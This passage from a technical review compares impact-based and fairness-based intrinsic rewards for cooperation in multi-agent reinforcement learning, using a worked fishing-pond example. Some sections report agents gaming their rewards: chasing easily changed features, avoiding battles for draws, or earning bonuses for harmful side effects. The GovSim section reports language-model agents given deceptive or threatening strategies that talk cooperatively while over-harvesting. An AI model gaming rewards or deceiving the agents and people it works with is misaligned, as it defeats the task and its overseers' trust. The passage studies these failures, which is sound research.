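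EMuReL's rewards in Cleanup also varied least between runs and were the most equal among agents, but the work was divided much less equally. In videos of agents from the end of training, one agent did the cleaning. It walked the length of the river, cleared its whole width on every crossing, and collected apples on the way back. The other four stayed in the field and ate. No agent fired the fining beam or blocked another's path.

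This is an efficient division of labour, but by the usual definition the other four are free-riders. The cleaner eats too, so its reward can be close to theirs, and equal rewards don't show who did the work. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues directly measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, using an effective number of cleaners. The pattern in the video also fits the incentives in EMuReL's formula. A cleaner who eats has a high impact and a positive reward, so the other four incur less guilt towards it and have less reason to help. One set of videos can't establish that these incentives caused the pattern, since self-interest alone could produce a similar division.

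### Missing controls

The experiments don't show whether EMuReL works because it measures impact. Inequity aversion is one control because it uses the same formula with every impact set to 1. But replacing those 1s with smaller, measured impacts both distinguishes between agents and raises everyone's guilt. A run with every impact fixed at EMuReL's average would separate these two effects. If the average were 0.3, for example, each agent would count 30% of the other agents' rewards, whatever they did.

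A stricter test would be to compute the impacts as usual and then randomly assign them to the wrong agents. Agents would face the same range of impacts and about the same total guilt, but the impact assigned to each agent would no longer be its own. If shuffled impacts led to the same total reward, the gain would have to come from something other than matching each impact to the agent that caused it.

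One possible explanation for EMuReL's results is the additional prediction task. Its agents learn to predict other agents' actions and the next state, and such tasks can improve an agent's representation of its environment even if the predictions aren't used in the reward. Jaques and colleagues tested this for social influence by training agents with a model of other agents but without the influence reward. These agents did better than plain A3C agents, but not as well as agents that also received the reward. The same control for EMuReL would be to train all its networks but leave the impacts out of the reward.

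Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi ran a version without the memory from the model of other agents, and another in Cleanup that used each step's reward instead of the smoothed one. Both earned less than the full method. The results are averages over only the best four runs, so they show what each version can achieve when training goes well but not how it usually performs. Both versions still multiply rewards by estimated impacts, so comparing them with the full method doesn't show what the impacts contribute.

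The paper lists several of its own limitations. Each agent has to know the actions of all the others, training takes a long time, and the method handles only a fixed list of possible actions. The researchers also didn't test it against more recent algorithms or in other environments.

### Results without impact: fairness and reward exchange

Several newer methods do well in the same kinds of games without measuring impact. Their results can't be compared directly with EMuReL's totals because the maps, group sizes and training times differ, but the newer studies often include inequity aversion, which gives a common reference point. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues found that in every game, agents needed some exchange of rewards to reach good outcomes.

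*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others' rewards with concern for fairness, and applies both to expected future rewards. In Cleanup, both agents in a pair learned to cooperate in 15 of 20 cases, compared with 5 of 20 with inequity aversion. In Harvest, the group's reward was 0.72 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.43. Every method produced high equality in Harvest, which suggests that equal rewards are easy to achieve there and are weak evidence of cooperation.

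*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange differences in reward. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

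Suppose the third fisher's catch of 30 was better than expected, and the other two have an average of 10 and did no better than usual. The third fisher sends the number 30 and receives −20 from each of them. The third fisher's reward for learning falls to 30 − 20 = 10, and the others' rewards rise to 10 + 20 = 30 each. The fishers keep their catches, but the one who took more learns that doing so wasn't worthwhile. Altmann and colleagues prove that in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, this exchange makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does.

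DRIVE's exchange uses no fixed weights or payments, so it should keep working when the size of the rewards changes. Altmann and colleagues tested this with rewards that grew, shrank, jumped or fluctuated during training. Over 20 runs in Harvest with 12 agents and constant rewards, the apples lasted longest under MATE, a method with fixed payments, with DRIVE slightly behind. When the rewards changed, cooperation under MATE broke down in most cases, while under DRIVE it either continued almost undisturbed or recovered after brief dips. However, DRIVE requires honest reports, because an agent that sends back false differences can cause others to be punished without reason.

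Like inequity aversion, DRIVE can't distinguish an agent that contributes from one that does nothing if their rewards are the same. Altmann and colleagues didn't test it in Cleanup, but there an agent that had cleaned all day and an agent that had done nothing would both report an average of zero and receive the same compensation. An impact measure could help distinguish them, but EMuReL removes the difference by multiplying impact by reward.

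### Judging others by one's own rewards

Inequity aversion, EMuReL and DRIVE all require agents to know what others earned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same predictor to what another agent sees and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the real rewards in inequity aversion and two other social preferences. In some versions, the agent also estimates how much the other can expect to earn from its present position.

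That look-ahead corrects a weakness of inequity aversion in Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues point out that past rewards make an eater look much better off than a cleaner, even though the cleaner's work will soon bring it apples too. With a strong guilt weight, agents that knew the real rewards stopped eating altogether. EMuReL also compares only past rewards, so it cannot count future apples.

The researchers trained groups of five in Cleanup and tested each chosen method on eight new runs. Two of the most productive results show why a total needs a closer look:

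| Outcome in Cleanup | Benevolent agents that know others' rewards | Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per episode | 1,530 | about 12% fewer |
| Division of cleaning | the two poorest agents do 96% | about a fifth each |
| Poorest agent | earns nothing | takes about a fifth of the apples |
| Nash welfare | 70 | 270 |

Benevolent agents gain when the average reward of the others rises. Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the agents' rewards, so it is low if any agent gets almost nothing. By total reward, the group that split into eaters and cleaners is more cooperative. Inequity-averse agents also produced more when they used estimated rewards instead of real ones, and the poorest agent got more than twice as much.

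Harvest was harder. Benevolent agents using estimated rewards doubled the total reward of plain PPO agents and ate their apples four times later on average. Benevolent agents using real rewards collected even more, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent. Inequity-averse agents using real rewards did worst, with a total of −1,935, because they either nearly stopped harvesting or fined one another.

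Mohamed and colleagues also included a control that the EMuReL experiments lack, in which agents received a rescaled version of their own reward and no information about anyone else. In Harvest, this control reached the highest Nash welfare. An intrinsic reward can therefore improve the outcome in Harvest just by changing how strongly an agent responds to its own apples, and the tax in EMuReL's formula also changes this response.

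Most of these experiments let agents see the whole map. When the researchers limited the view to a 15 × 15 window, the same size as in EMuReL, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead calculated another agent's prospects from a different part of the map, which produced gaps between agents that didn't exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. Benevolent agents maintained their full-view production in Cleanup when they used the estimates only to adjust how strongly they learned from each action and left the reward itself unchanged.

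## Using impact to reward effort in teams with one goal

In Cleanup and Harvest, cooperation breaks down because each agent has its own reward and can get more of it by acting selfishly. In a fully cooperative task, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at the others' expense. The team still faces the credit assignment problem, and the reward may come so rarely that the agents never discover how to get it.

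Suppose a log blocks the stream that feeds the pond, and the fishers share a reward of 100 once the log has moved five metres. It moves one metre whenever two fishers push it the same way in the same step. If two of them stand beside it and each picks one of four directions at random, both pick the right direction once in 16 steps on average, and five times in a row about once in a million attempts. Until the log has moved all five metres, every action earns zero, including doing nothing. With a reward for impact, the fishers would earn something the first time the log moves.

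A team trained on a simple shared reward can learn to avoid its task. In simulated StarCraft II battles, a team can earn +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) notes that teams trained on such rewards with QMIX, a standard method for agents with a common goal, often learn to avoid the enemy and settle for a draw. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in pairs of language model agents trained so that one plans and the other carries out the steps, where one of the two tended to dominate. An agent that contributes little is usually called a "lazy agent", though unlike a free-rider it gains nothing by being idle.

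### Influence-based exploration

An early method rewarded agents for changing what happens to their teammates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, studied tasks where agents can make progress only at certain "interaction points". In one of them, two agents must both get through a door that opens only while one of them stands on a switch. Their first method, EITI, gives agent 1 the reward

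log [ p(s₂′ | s, a) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

The numerator is the probability of agent 2's next state s₂′, given both agents' states and actions. The denominator is the same probability given only agent 2's state and action. If agent 1 is on the switch for one in ten of agent 2's attempts to pass, agent 2 gets through with probability 0.1 on average, but always when agent 1 is there. Agent 1 then receives a reward of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, for standing on the switch when agent 2 passes. In parts of the maze where the agents can't affect each other, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero.

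The second method, EDTI, also considers whether the influence is worth anything:

u₂ + γ · [ 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s, a) ] · V₂(s′)

Here u₂ is agent 2's curiosity reward for visiting unfamiliar states, γ is the discount factor, and V₂(s′) is the future reward agent 2 can expect from the new state, including curiosity reward. For the switch, the bracketed term is 0.9. While every room is new, V₂ is high behind any door. As curiosity fades, V₂ stays high only behind doors that lead to the team's reward.

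Wang and colleagues tested this difference in a maze with three doors, only one of which led to the reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still treated the doors equally, while EDTI clearly favoured the right one and its agents performed better. EITI did better in tasks where every interaction helped, because EDTI first has to learn the values. Both methods solved the two-agent door task within 9,000 updates, but agents rewarded for social influence (changes in a teammate's choice of action) did not, even with curiosity added.

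The researchers also tried adding agent 2's expected reward directly to agent 1's, without subtracting the reward agent 2 could expect regardless of agent 1. This gave the agents a confusing signal, because agent 1 was also rewarded for whatever agent 2 discovered alone.

*Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2020) instead gives agents a bonus for joint actions whose result a model can't predict by combining each agent's separate effect. Two fishers would earn this bonus for pushing a log that neither could move alone, but not for carrying a bucket each. In simulated locomotion and two-armed manipulation tasks, agents learned more efficiently with this bonus than with the rare task reward alone or with an ordinary curiosity reward.

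### LAIES and the fully lazy agent

*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) defines laziness by an agent's effect on the environment. It divides the state into an internal part, such as the agents' own positions, and an external part, such as the enemies in a battle or the ball in a football match. An agent is fully lazy if its action has no causal effect on the external part, so running in circles counts as lazy.

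Liu and colleagues' method, LAIES, trains a model to predict the next external state. To measure one agent's effect, it predicts the result of the agent's real action and of every other action the agent could have taken, then averages the predictions for the alternatives. The effect is the squared difference between the prediction for the real action and that average. LAIES rewards each agent for its individual effect and adds a collaborative reward for the effect of the joint action. Liu and colleagues report the best results of any method at the time in versions of StarCraft and a football simulator where rewards are rare.

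Comparing an action with the average of its alternatives can hide a real effect. Suppose the third fisher can take 10, 20 or 30 fish while the other two take 10 each. The next stock is then 87.5, 75 or 62.5. If the third fisher takes 20, the stock is 75, which is also the average for the two alternatives. The fisher's estimated effect is therefore zero, and the fisher looks fully lazy.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The designer must be able to separate internal from external states, and laziness may involve more than a failure to affect external states. For example, an agent that guards a goal nobody attacks may be doing its job without changing anything.

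### FIM: sustained effects on what rarely changes

The Focusing Influence Mechanism (FIM), by Park and colleagues, doesn't require the designer to choose the external features. For each number d in the state, it calculates

Inf_d = Σᵢ ( |ŝ_d(a) − s_d| − E[ |ŝ_d(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − s_d| ] )

Here s_d is the current value and ŝ_d(a) is the value a learned model predicts after the joint action a. The expectation is over random actions a′ᵢ of agent i, with the others' actions held fixed. The formula compares the sizes of two changes, whereas per-agent impact compares the two resulting states. If an agent pushes a box one cell to the right, and the random alternative would have pushed it one cell to the left, the two results are two cells apart, but FIM's influence is zero because both pushes move the box by one cell.

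The reward also depends on persistence and on a weight w_d for each number:

reward = Σ_d w_d · Inf_d · max(e_d, 1)

The trace e_d is a running total of past influence on d, which shrinks by 1% per step. If two agents have an influence of 1.75 on the same box for three steps, and the weight is 1, they earn 1.75, then 3.1, then 6.1. The rising reward encourages them to stay with one box.

The weights are larger for numbers whose changes have low entropy, meaning that the changes vary little under the team's current behaviour. In one football scenario, the entropy score was 0.27 for the opposing goalkeeper's position and 0.73 for an attacker's own position. With the published settings, the goalkeeper's position gets about 100 times the weight of the attacker's. In another scenario, the trained attackers drew the goalkeeper out of position and then scored.

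### The Push-2-Box test

Park and colleagues used a small task to show why FIM needs both parts. Two agents share a grid with two boxes, and the team earns 100 if either box reaches a wall in time and −1 otherwise. A box moves one cell when one agent pushes it and two cells when both push together, so they have to push the same box to finish in time.

Only the full method solved the task. QMIX without impact rewards failed, as did two other exploration methods. FIM's influence reward failed when it used the trace but equal weights, because the agents spread their influence over all eight numbers in the state, including their own coordinates. With the weights but no trace, the agents interacted more with the boxes but didn't stay with one. LAIES targeted the boxes' positions and still failed, so choosing the right features wasn't enough.

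Equal weights can mislead the agents. Suppose both agents push a box to the right, and only one of their eight possible moves pushes it that way. Replacing either agent's move with a random one lowers the box's expected movement from 2 cells to 1.125, so each agent's influence on the box is 0.875, for a total of 1.75. But each agent's own coordinates count too. A random move changes each coordinate with probability 0.75, so a move to the right scores 0.25 for the horizontal coordinate and −0.75 for the vertical one. Across both agents, these scores lower the first step's reward from 1.75 to 0.75. The agents would have earned 1 if both had walked diagonally across an empty part of the grid.

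The same kind of problem appeared in larger tasks. When the reward included features that are easy to change, such as an ally's position, agents exploited them instead of working on the task. The researchers compared FIM's weights with equal weights, a hand-picked set of features like that of LAIES, and weights based on how little each number changes on average. FIM's weights gave the best overall results, though some alternatives came close in two of the four scenarios.

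In one difficult StarCraft battle, FIM reached a 60% win rate after 5.3 million steps, while QMIX needed 13.1 million even with frequent rewards for progress. FIM also raised the average score in a cooperative cooking game from 195.7 to 218.5. The prediction model's error rose during training while the win rate improved, so part of FIM's benefit may not come from accurate impact estimates. Park and colleagues suggest that these errors may act like curiosity and lead the agents to unfamiliar situations.

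FIM gives rare changes more weight, on the assumption that they are useful. In the battles, the weights on the allies' health rose because the team had been avoiding combat. The researchers welcome this because it draws the agents into the fight, but it also gives the team a bonus when its own units are hurt. A vase that nobody has touched would get a high weight for the same reason. FIM can therefore reward the changes that penalties on side effects are meant to prevent, unless the task reward outweighs the bonus.

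### LEICA: better than the agent's own average

LEICA, by Kim and colleagues, replaces the random action with the agent's own average behaviour. For each number that the team's actions change directly, it calculates

Δᵢ = |ŝ(aᵢ) − s| − Σ πᵢ(a′) · |ŝ(a′) − s|

As in COMA, the sum is an average under the agent's policy πᵢ. The agent's bonus is 0.03 times the weighted sum of these differences. The weights combine each number's influence on the opponents' later response with its value to the team.

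The choice of baseline affects how long the bonus lasts. Suppose an agent pushes a box one cell in half of its steps. With its average impact of 0.5 as the baseline, it gains 0.5 for each push and loses 0.5 for each step without one. Once it pushes in every step, its average is 1 and the bonus is zero, so only the team's reward guides further learning. With a random baseline, the agent would keep getting a bonus for the same push.

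In LEICA's main experiments, teams fought opponents that differed in how they moved, chose targets and attacked, and in how far away they started. There were 189 combinations. Each team trained against 3, 10 or 30 of them and then also faced some it hadn't met. The win rates below are averages over five battles, the three training sizes and eight runs of each:

| Training | Opponents met in training | New opponents |
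|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 58.1% | 33.9% |
| LAIES, added to QMIX | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| MAPPO (PPO for teams) | 61.0% | 34.5% |
| MAPPO with a module that recognises the opponent's type | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| LEICA | 78.2% | 59.5% |

Recognising the type of opponent helped much less than also rewarding the agents for changes that affect how the opponent responds. LEICA's lead over the other methods was statistically significant at every training size. But with 30 training opponents, LEICA won only 33.9% of battles against new opponents, or 45.9% when the researchers specified by hand which numbers the actions change directly.

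In other tests with 10 training opponents, the hand-specified version won 56.5% of battles against new opponents with the impact bonus and 28.1% without it. Keeping the bonus but not subtracting the agent's average lowered the win rate to 17.0%, below plain MAPPO's 19.7%. One likely reason is that the subtraction makes the expected bonus zero in every situation. Without it, agents can earn a larger bonus by seeking out situations where large changes are easy, whether or not those changes help them win.

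How the state is divided also matters. Randomly assigning 10% of the state's numbers to the wrong group lowered the win rate to 39.1%, no better than the 43.6% of a version that didn't divide the state. LEICA's advantage also depends on the agents carrying out the actions they choose. When random actions replaced 40% of the chosen ones, both LEICA and MAPPO lost every battle against new opponents.

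### MAGIC: several steps, filtered by the team's progress

FIM and LEICA both measure an action's immediate effect, although LEICA's weights consider the opponents' next response. MAGIC, by Yu and colleagues, follows the real action and 64 alternatives over several steps. In each predicted future, the agents respond according to their current policies, so the effect can pass through their later choices. Its raw score is

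cᵢ = average over steps h, teammates j and alternatives k of ‖ z_j(real, h) − z_j(k, h) ‖

where z_j holds teammate j's features, such as position and health. Suppose an agent steps out of a corridor so that a teammate can pass two steps later. A one-step comparison gives it no credit because the teammate hasn't moved yet.

A large effect on a teammate can also be harmful, for example if the agent blocks its way. MAGIC therefore multiplies the score by a gate κ, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage:

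advantage = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

The advantage is the team's reward r plus the discounted value of its new situation, minus the value of its old one. After rescaling, a step with average advantage gives a gate of 0.5, and a step one standard deviation below average still gives 0.27, so the gate reduces the reward for harmful effects without removing it. All agents share the same gate, so an agent that blocks a teammate while another wins the fight still earns a large bonus.

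Across six StarCraft maps, MAGIC won 86.0% of battles on average, compared with 73.3% for MAPPO and 78.1% for SCIC, an earlier method that rewards one-step causal influence. Yu and colleagues also tested its parts on three of these maps:

| Method | Corridor | 5 marines against 6 | Mixed units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no impact reward | 54.8% | 90.5% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| One step, with gate | 73.1% | 92.4% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
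| Three steps, no gate | 77.5% | 91.8% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Three steps, with gate | 83.4% | 95.6% | 87.3% | 88.8% |

Predicting further ahead helps only while the predictions remain accurate, and an inaccurate impact reward can be worse than none. The average win rate peaked at three steps and fell to 74.7% at eight and 68.2% at ten, both below the 75.6% of teams with no impact reward. By ten steps, the model's predictions no longer distinguished actions with large effects from those with small ones.

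The researchers prove that the bonus can't change which policy is best if its largest possible total is smaller than the gap in reward between the best policy and every other policy. This condition is hard to meet when policies choose actions with probabilities, because a tiny change to the best policy's probabilities barely changes the reward, so there is usually no gap.

### Gains with and without weighting

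Impact rewards can help before anyone weights them by what matters for the task, but the benefit varies widely. The middle column of the table shows the simpler versions of each method:

| Test | No impact reward | Simpler impact reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIM, Push-2-Box | fails | fails with equal weights | succeeds |
| MAGIC, three StarCraft maps | 75.6% | 84.4% without the gate | 88.8% |
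| LEICA, new opponents | 28.1% | 37.1% weighted by value alone, 40.2% by influence alone | 56.5% |

In MAGIC's tests, ungated impact provided two-thirds of the average gain, 8.8 of 13.2 percentage points. Most of that came from the corridor map, and on the other two maps the gate added more than the ungated reward did. Even the ungated version leaves out an agent's changes to its own position, which misled the agents in Push-2-Box.

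LEICA's tests don't include equal weights, so they don't show what unweighted impact would achieve. Each weighting score added 9 to 12 points alone, and the two together added 28. FIM's results depend on the task. In the StarCraft battle of three units against five, its influence reward with equal weights improved on QMIX, which failed there.

These differences fit what Wang and colleagues found in their mazes. If most of the changes an agent can make are useful, an unweighted reward guides it in the right direction and works sooner, because there are no weights to learn first. If most changes are irrelevant, the agent earns its bonus by making those.

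Choosing features by hand, as LAIES does, may not be enough either. In LEICA's experiments, adding LAIES's reward to QMIX lowered the win rate against new opponents from 33.9% to 21.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to LAIES, though. Kim and colleagues had to write their own version of it, and their battles already rewarded the team for damaging enemies, whereas Liu and colleagues designed LAIES for tasks where rewards are rare.

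## Whether impact measures cooperativeness

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi write that environmental impact makes agents "continuously measure the cooperativeness of their fellows". Their argument rests on Cleanup, where cleaning the river is both the helpful act and the one that changes the environment most. They don't argue this for Harvest, where the helpful act is to leave an apple on its tree. If impact is measured against what would have happened without the agent, sparing the last apple in a patch has no impact, while eating it has a large one if the features capture the loss of the patch.

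The same problem appears in the pond example. Suppose a newcomer releases 10 fish after the three fishers have taken their 50. The next stock is 75 instead of 62.5, so the newcomer's impact is 12.5. The first fisher, who takes 10 fish, also has an impact of 12.5. The two effects have opposite signs, but both the absolute difference and EMuReL's squared distance drop the sign.

### Signed features and a fair share

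The best reply to this objection is that the designer can choose a better measure. If the feature is something everyone wants more of, the designer can subtract the comparison state from the actual one and keep the sign. The designer can also replace removal with a fair share as the baseline. The table shows four things the first fisher could do while the other two take 10 and 30:

| First fisher's action | Next stock | Unsigned impact, removal | Signed impact, removal | Signed impact, share of 6⅔ |
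|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 10 | 62.5 | 12.5 | −12.5 | −4.2 |
| Takes 4 | 70 | 5 | −5 | +3.3 |
| Stays at home | 75 | 0 | 0 | +8.3 |
| Adds 10 | 87.5 | 12.5 | +12.5 | +20.8 |

The sign of the score separates restocking from fishing, but the score doesn't reward restraint. A fisher who takes only 4 fish scores −5, below a passer-by who never fishes. The share baseline corrects this, because any catch below 6⅔ gets a positive score. In Cleanup, using a fair share of cleaning as the baseline would make the same correction and give an idle agent a negative score.

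With this reply, much of the claim holds, but only because the designer has decided that more fish are better and how many each fisher may take. Impact then shows how far each fisher is from that norm. A fuller pond also isn't always better. If all three stay at home, nobody eats, and the next stock is 100, the same as if they had taken 20 between them.

### KindMARL: impact relative to what was possible

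The developers of EMuReL tried a different correction. Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023), in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present KindMARL, which estimates a fellow's "intention" by comparing its action with its alternatives:

intention = change after the actual action / largest change after any available action

Each change is half the squared distance between the features before the step and the features predicted after it. An agent far from the river can therefore still get a high score, even though none of its possible actions would change much.

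The ratio corrects for opportunity but still doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful impact. Suppose the third fisher can take up to 30 fish while the others take 10 each. Taking 30 lowers the stock by 37.5 and scores 1. Taking 10 lowers it by 12.5 and scores 0.11 after squaring, and staying at home scores 0. Overfishing therefore gets the highest score for kind intention.

KindMARL also uses impact in the opposite direction from EMuReL. It multiplies the guilt itself by the fellow's intention:

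guilt = β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ dₖⱼ · max(wₖ − wⱼ, 0)

Here dₖⱼ is agent j's intention as agent k estimates it, and the other symbols are as in EMuReL. A high-impact fellow now increases the agent's guilt, whereas in EMuReL it reduces that guilt. This helps in Cleanup, because an agent that has cleaned without eating causes more guilt than one that has done nothing, a difference EMuReL does not capture. But in Harvest, a fellow that earned less because it left apples to regrow has low impact, so an agent that ate more has little guilt towards it.

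Both methods nevertheless raised the total reward. KindMARL agents earned 757 in Cleanup, compared with 471 for agents trained on their own rewards. In Harvest they earned 679, compared with 686 for EMuReL agents and 622 for agents trained on their own rewards. The two methods' formulas respond to impact in opposite ways but did about equally well in Harvest, so the Harvest totals are weak evidence that impact identifies cooperators.

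### Effects on another agent's return

Measuring effects on what other agents earn avoids having to decide which features are good. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the impact of agent i on agent j in a given state as

Uᵢⱼ = max Qⱼ(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ)) − min Qⱼ(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ))

The maximum and minimum are over agent i's possible actions aᵢ, with the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ held fixed. Qⱼ is agent j's expected future reward, relative to its long-run average. State impact measurement averages U over the joint actions the agents are likely to take in one state. Total impact measurement also averages U over all the states they visit.

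Suppose the first fisher's future return is a tenth of the next stock. If the third fisher can take anything from 0 to 30 fish while the others take 10 each, that return lies between 6.25 and 10, so U is 3.75 whether the third fisher actually takes 30 fish or none. U measures how much an agent could affect another, which is useful for deciding whom to watch, but it doesn't measure what the agent did.

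Pieroth and colleagues tested the measure in a game where three agents collect coins on a grid. Every coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but the owner loses 2 if agent 1 takes a coin belonging to agent 2 or 3, or if agent 2 takes one belonging to agent 3. Although the method wasn't given these rules, its results showed that agent 1 had a large impact on everyone, agent 2 mainly on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. The trained agents took each other's coins as well as their own. Agent 1's measured impact could also have been high if it had left the other agents' coins alone, as long as it could reach them.

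To measure conduct, an analyst could use the same estimates but subtract the return under a baseline action from the return under the actual one. With a share of 6⅔ as the baseline, the third fisher's catch of 30 lowers the first fisher's return from 9.2 to 6.25, a signed effect of −2.9. The first fisher can estimate this from its own rewards and everyone's actions. An outsider would need to know the first fisher's rewards.

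Estimation errors also bias the original measure upward. The measure subtracts a minimum from a maximum, which never gives a negative number, so noise makes unconnected agents look influential. In tests with five agents, Pieroth and colleagues found the largest errors where the fewest agents actually affected one another.

### Considerate rewards

Considerate rewards, one of the methods compared with RECON, make other agents' interests part of an agent's own objective. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start with a case in which one agent finishes its task before the others act. At its last step, the agent receives

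α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a possible value function, which gives the future reward someone could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability of V. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's.

Suppose the first two fishers have taken 10 fish each and will later catch everything left in the pond, so V is the next stock. If the third fisher takes x fish, and α₁ and γ are both 1, its reward is x + α₂ · (100 − 1.25x). Each extra fish it takes adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 1.25 · α₂, so if α₂ is above 0.8, the fisher does best by taking nothing.

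This formula rewards the level of others' welfare, which is enough for training but not for judging an agent. After a good season, the third fisher would score well no matter how much it caught. Another version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent loses reward for making others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for making them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent could still do harm and then just enough good to cancel it.

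The method requires a list of possible value functions and their probabilities, though the designer doesn't have to know how many other agents exist. If all the agents act at once, it needs probabilities for their reward functions instead, and assumes that their policies don't change. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids having to know others' rewards by projecting the agent's own rewards onto them. This would work for three fishers who all want fish, but not for a neighbour who wants a quiet pond.

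### Counterfactual harm and benefit

Adding up everyone's interests can hide that one agent gained at another's expense. Suppose the first fisher drives 10 fish from the second fisher's end of the pond to the third's. Neither the stock nor a considerate reward with equal weights changes.

The definitions by Richens and colleagues keep losses and gains apart:

harm = E[ max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)) ]

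benefit = E[ max(0, U(actual outcome) − U(default outcome)) ]

U is the affected person's utility, and the expectation covers what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. If each fish within reach is worth 1, driving the fish away harms the second fisher by 10 and benefits the third by 10.

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility. Of the two treatments that each raise survival from 50% to 80%, the one that never kills has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while the other has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. A designer can make an agent prefer the first treatment by subtracting λ times the harm from the agent's utility. With λ = 1, the agent accepts one extra unit of harm only for at least two extra units of benefit.

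This approach gives the most informative description of conduct but also needs the most information. The analyst must know each affected person's utility, choose a default action, and have a causal model of what would have happened under that default. A benefit also doesn't prove a cooperative motive, since a fisher might restock the pond only to sell fishing permits.

### Measures that need no counterfactual

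Researchers often avoid these requirements by measuring outcomes or counting particular actions:

| Measure | What it records | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | average time at which agents collect rewards | the group |
| Peace | average number of agents still in play, not removed by a beam | the group |
| Contribution | "Clean" actions by all agents, per time step | the group, from counts for each agent |
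| Mutual metric | how equally agents share those actions | the group |
| Tiles cleaned, own-colour coins collected | helpful or harmless actions | each agent or the group |
| Apples remaining | the state of the resource | the group |
| Over-use rate | share of harvests above the sustainable limit | the group, or each agent if split up |

Perolat and colleagues introduced the sustainability and peace measures. In the fishing example, sustainability is the average season in which fish are caught. If the three fishers take 50 fish a season until the pond is empty, the average is season 1.7. If they take 20 a season for six seasons, it is 3.5. We can tell from the lower average that they overfished in the first case, but not who was responsible.

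The contribution and mutual metrics come from *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. In Cleanup, pairs trained with that paper's method used the cleaning beam 0.30 times per step and pairs trained on their average reward used it 0.28 times, but the second group's total reward was 42% lower. A count of cleaning actions doesn't show how much waste they removed or whether anyone ate the apples that grew. The mutual metric separated the groups more clearly, at 0.74 for the first and 0 for the second, where one agent did all the cleaning. The paper gives neither metric for Harvest, where restraint isn't an action a researcher can simply count.

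SocialJax (Guo et al.) uses a separate measure for each game. One of the clearest is the number of blue mushrooms an agent eats, because blue mushrooms reward only the other agents. The number of apples left on the map is less reliable. In the open version of Harvest, altruistic agents left about 38 apples and earned about 255, while agents that shared a common reward left 24 and earned 420.

### One uncooperative agent among four

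Language-model experiments can show what a single agent's conduct does to a group, because researchers can change its instructions and run the group again. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, did this in GovSim, a simulation where agents discuss how to use a shared resource and then harvest it. They ran groups of four for up to 12 rounds, with either four cooperative agents or three and one uncooperative one. The uncooperative agent followed one of six strategies, such as greed, threats or deception, and the table averages over them:

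| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Over-use, all cooperative | Over-use, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 34% | 76.7% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | 43% | 80% |

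These re-runs let the other agents respond, unlike a formula that holds their actions fixed. Replacing one cooperative GPT-5-mini agent shortened its group's survival by six rounds. The same change made no difference to a Mistral 7B group, which exhausted the resource in the first round either way. An agent's effect on survival therefore depends on the other agents in its group as well as on its own behavior.

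The over-use rate measures how often harvests exceed the limit, but not by how much. In the pond, all three catches exceed 6⅔, so the rate is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the third fisher took 7 fish instead of 30. The rate also does not reflect what agents say. Agents could use cooperative-sounding language under both the greedy and the deceptive strategies, and the resource lasted longer under the deceptive one.

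### Contributions that help nobody

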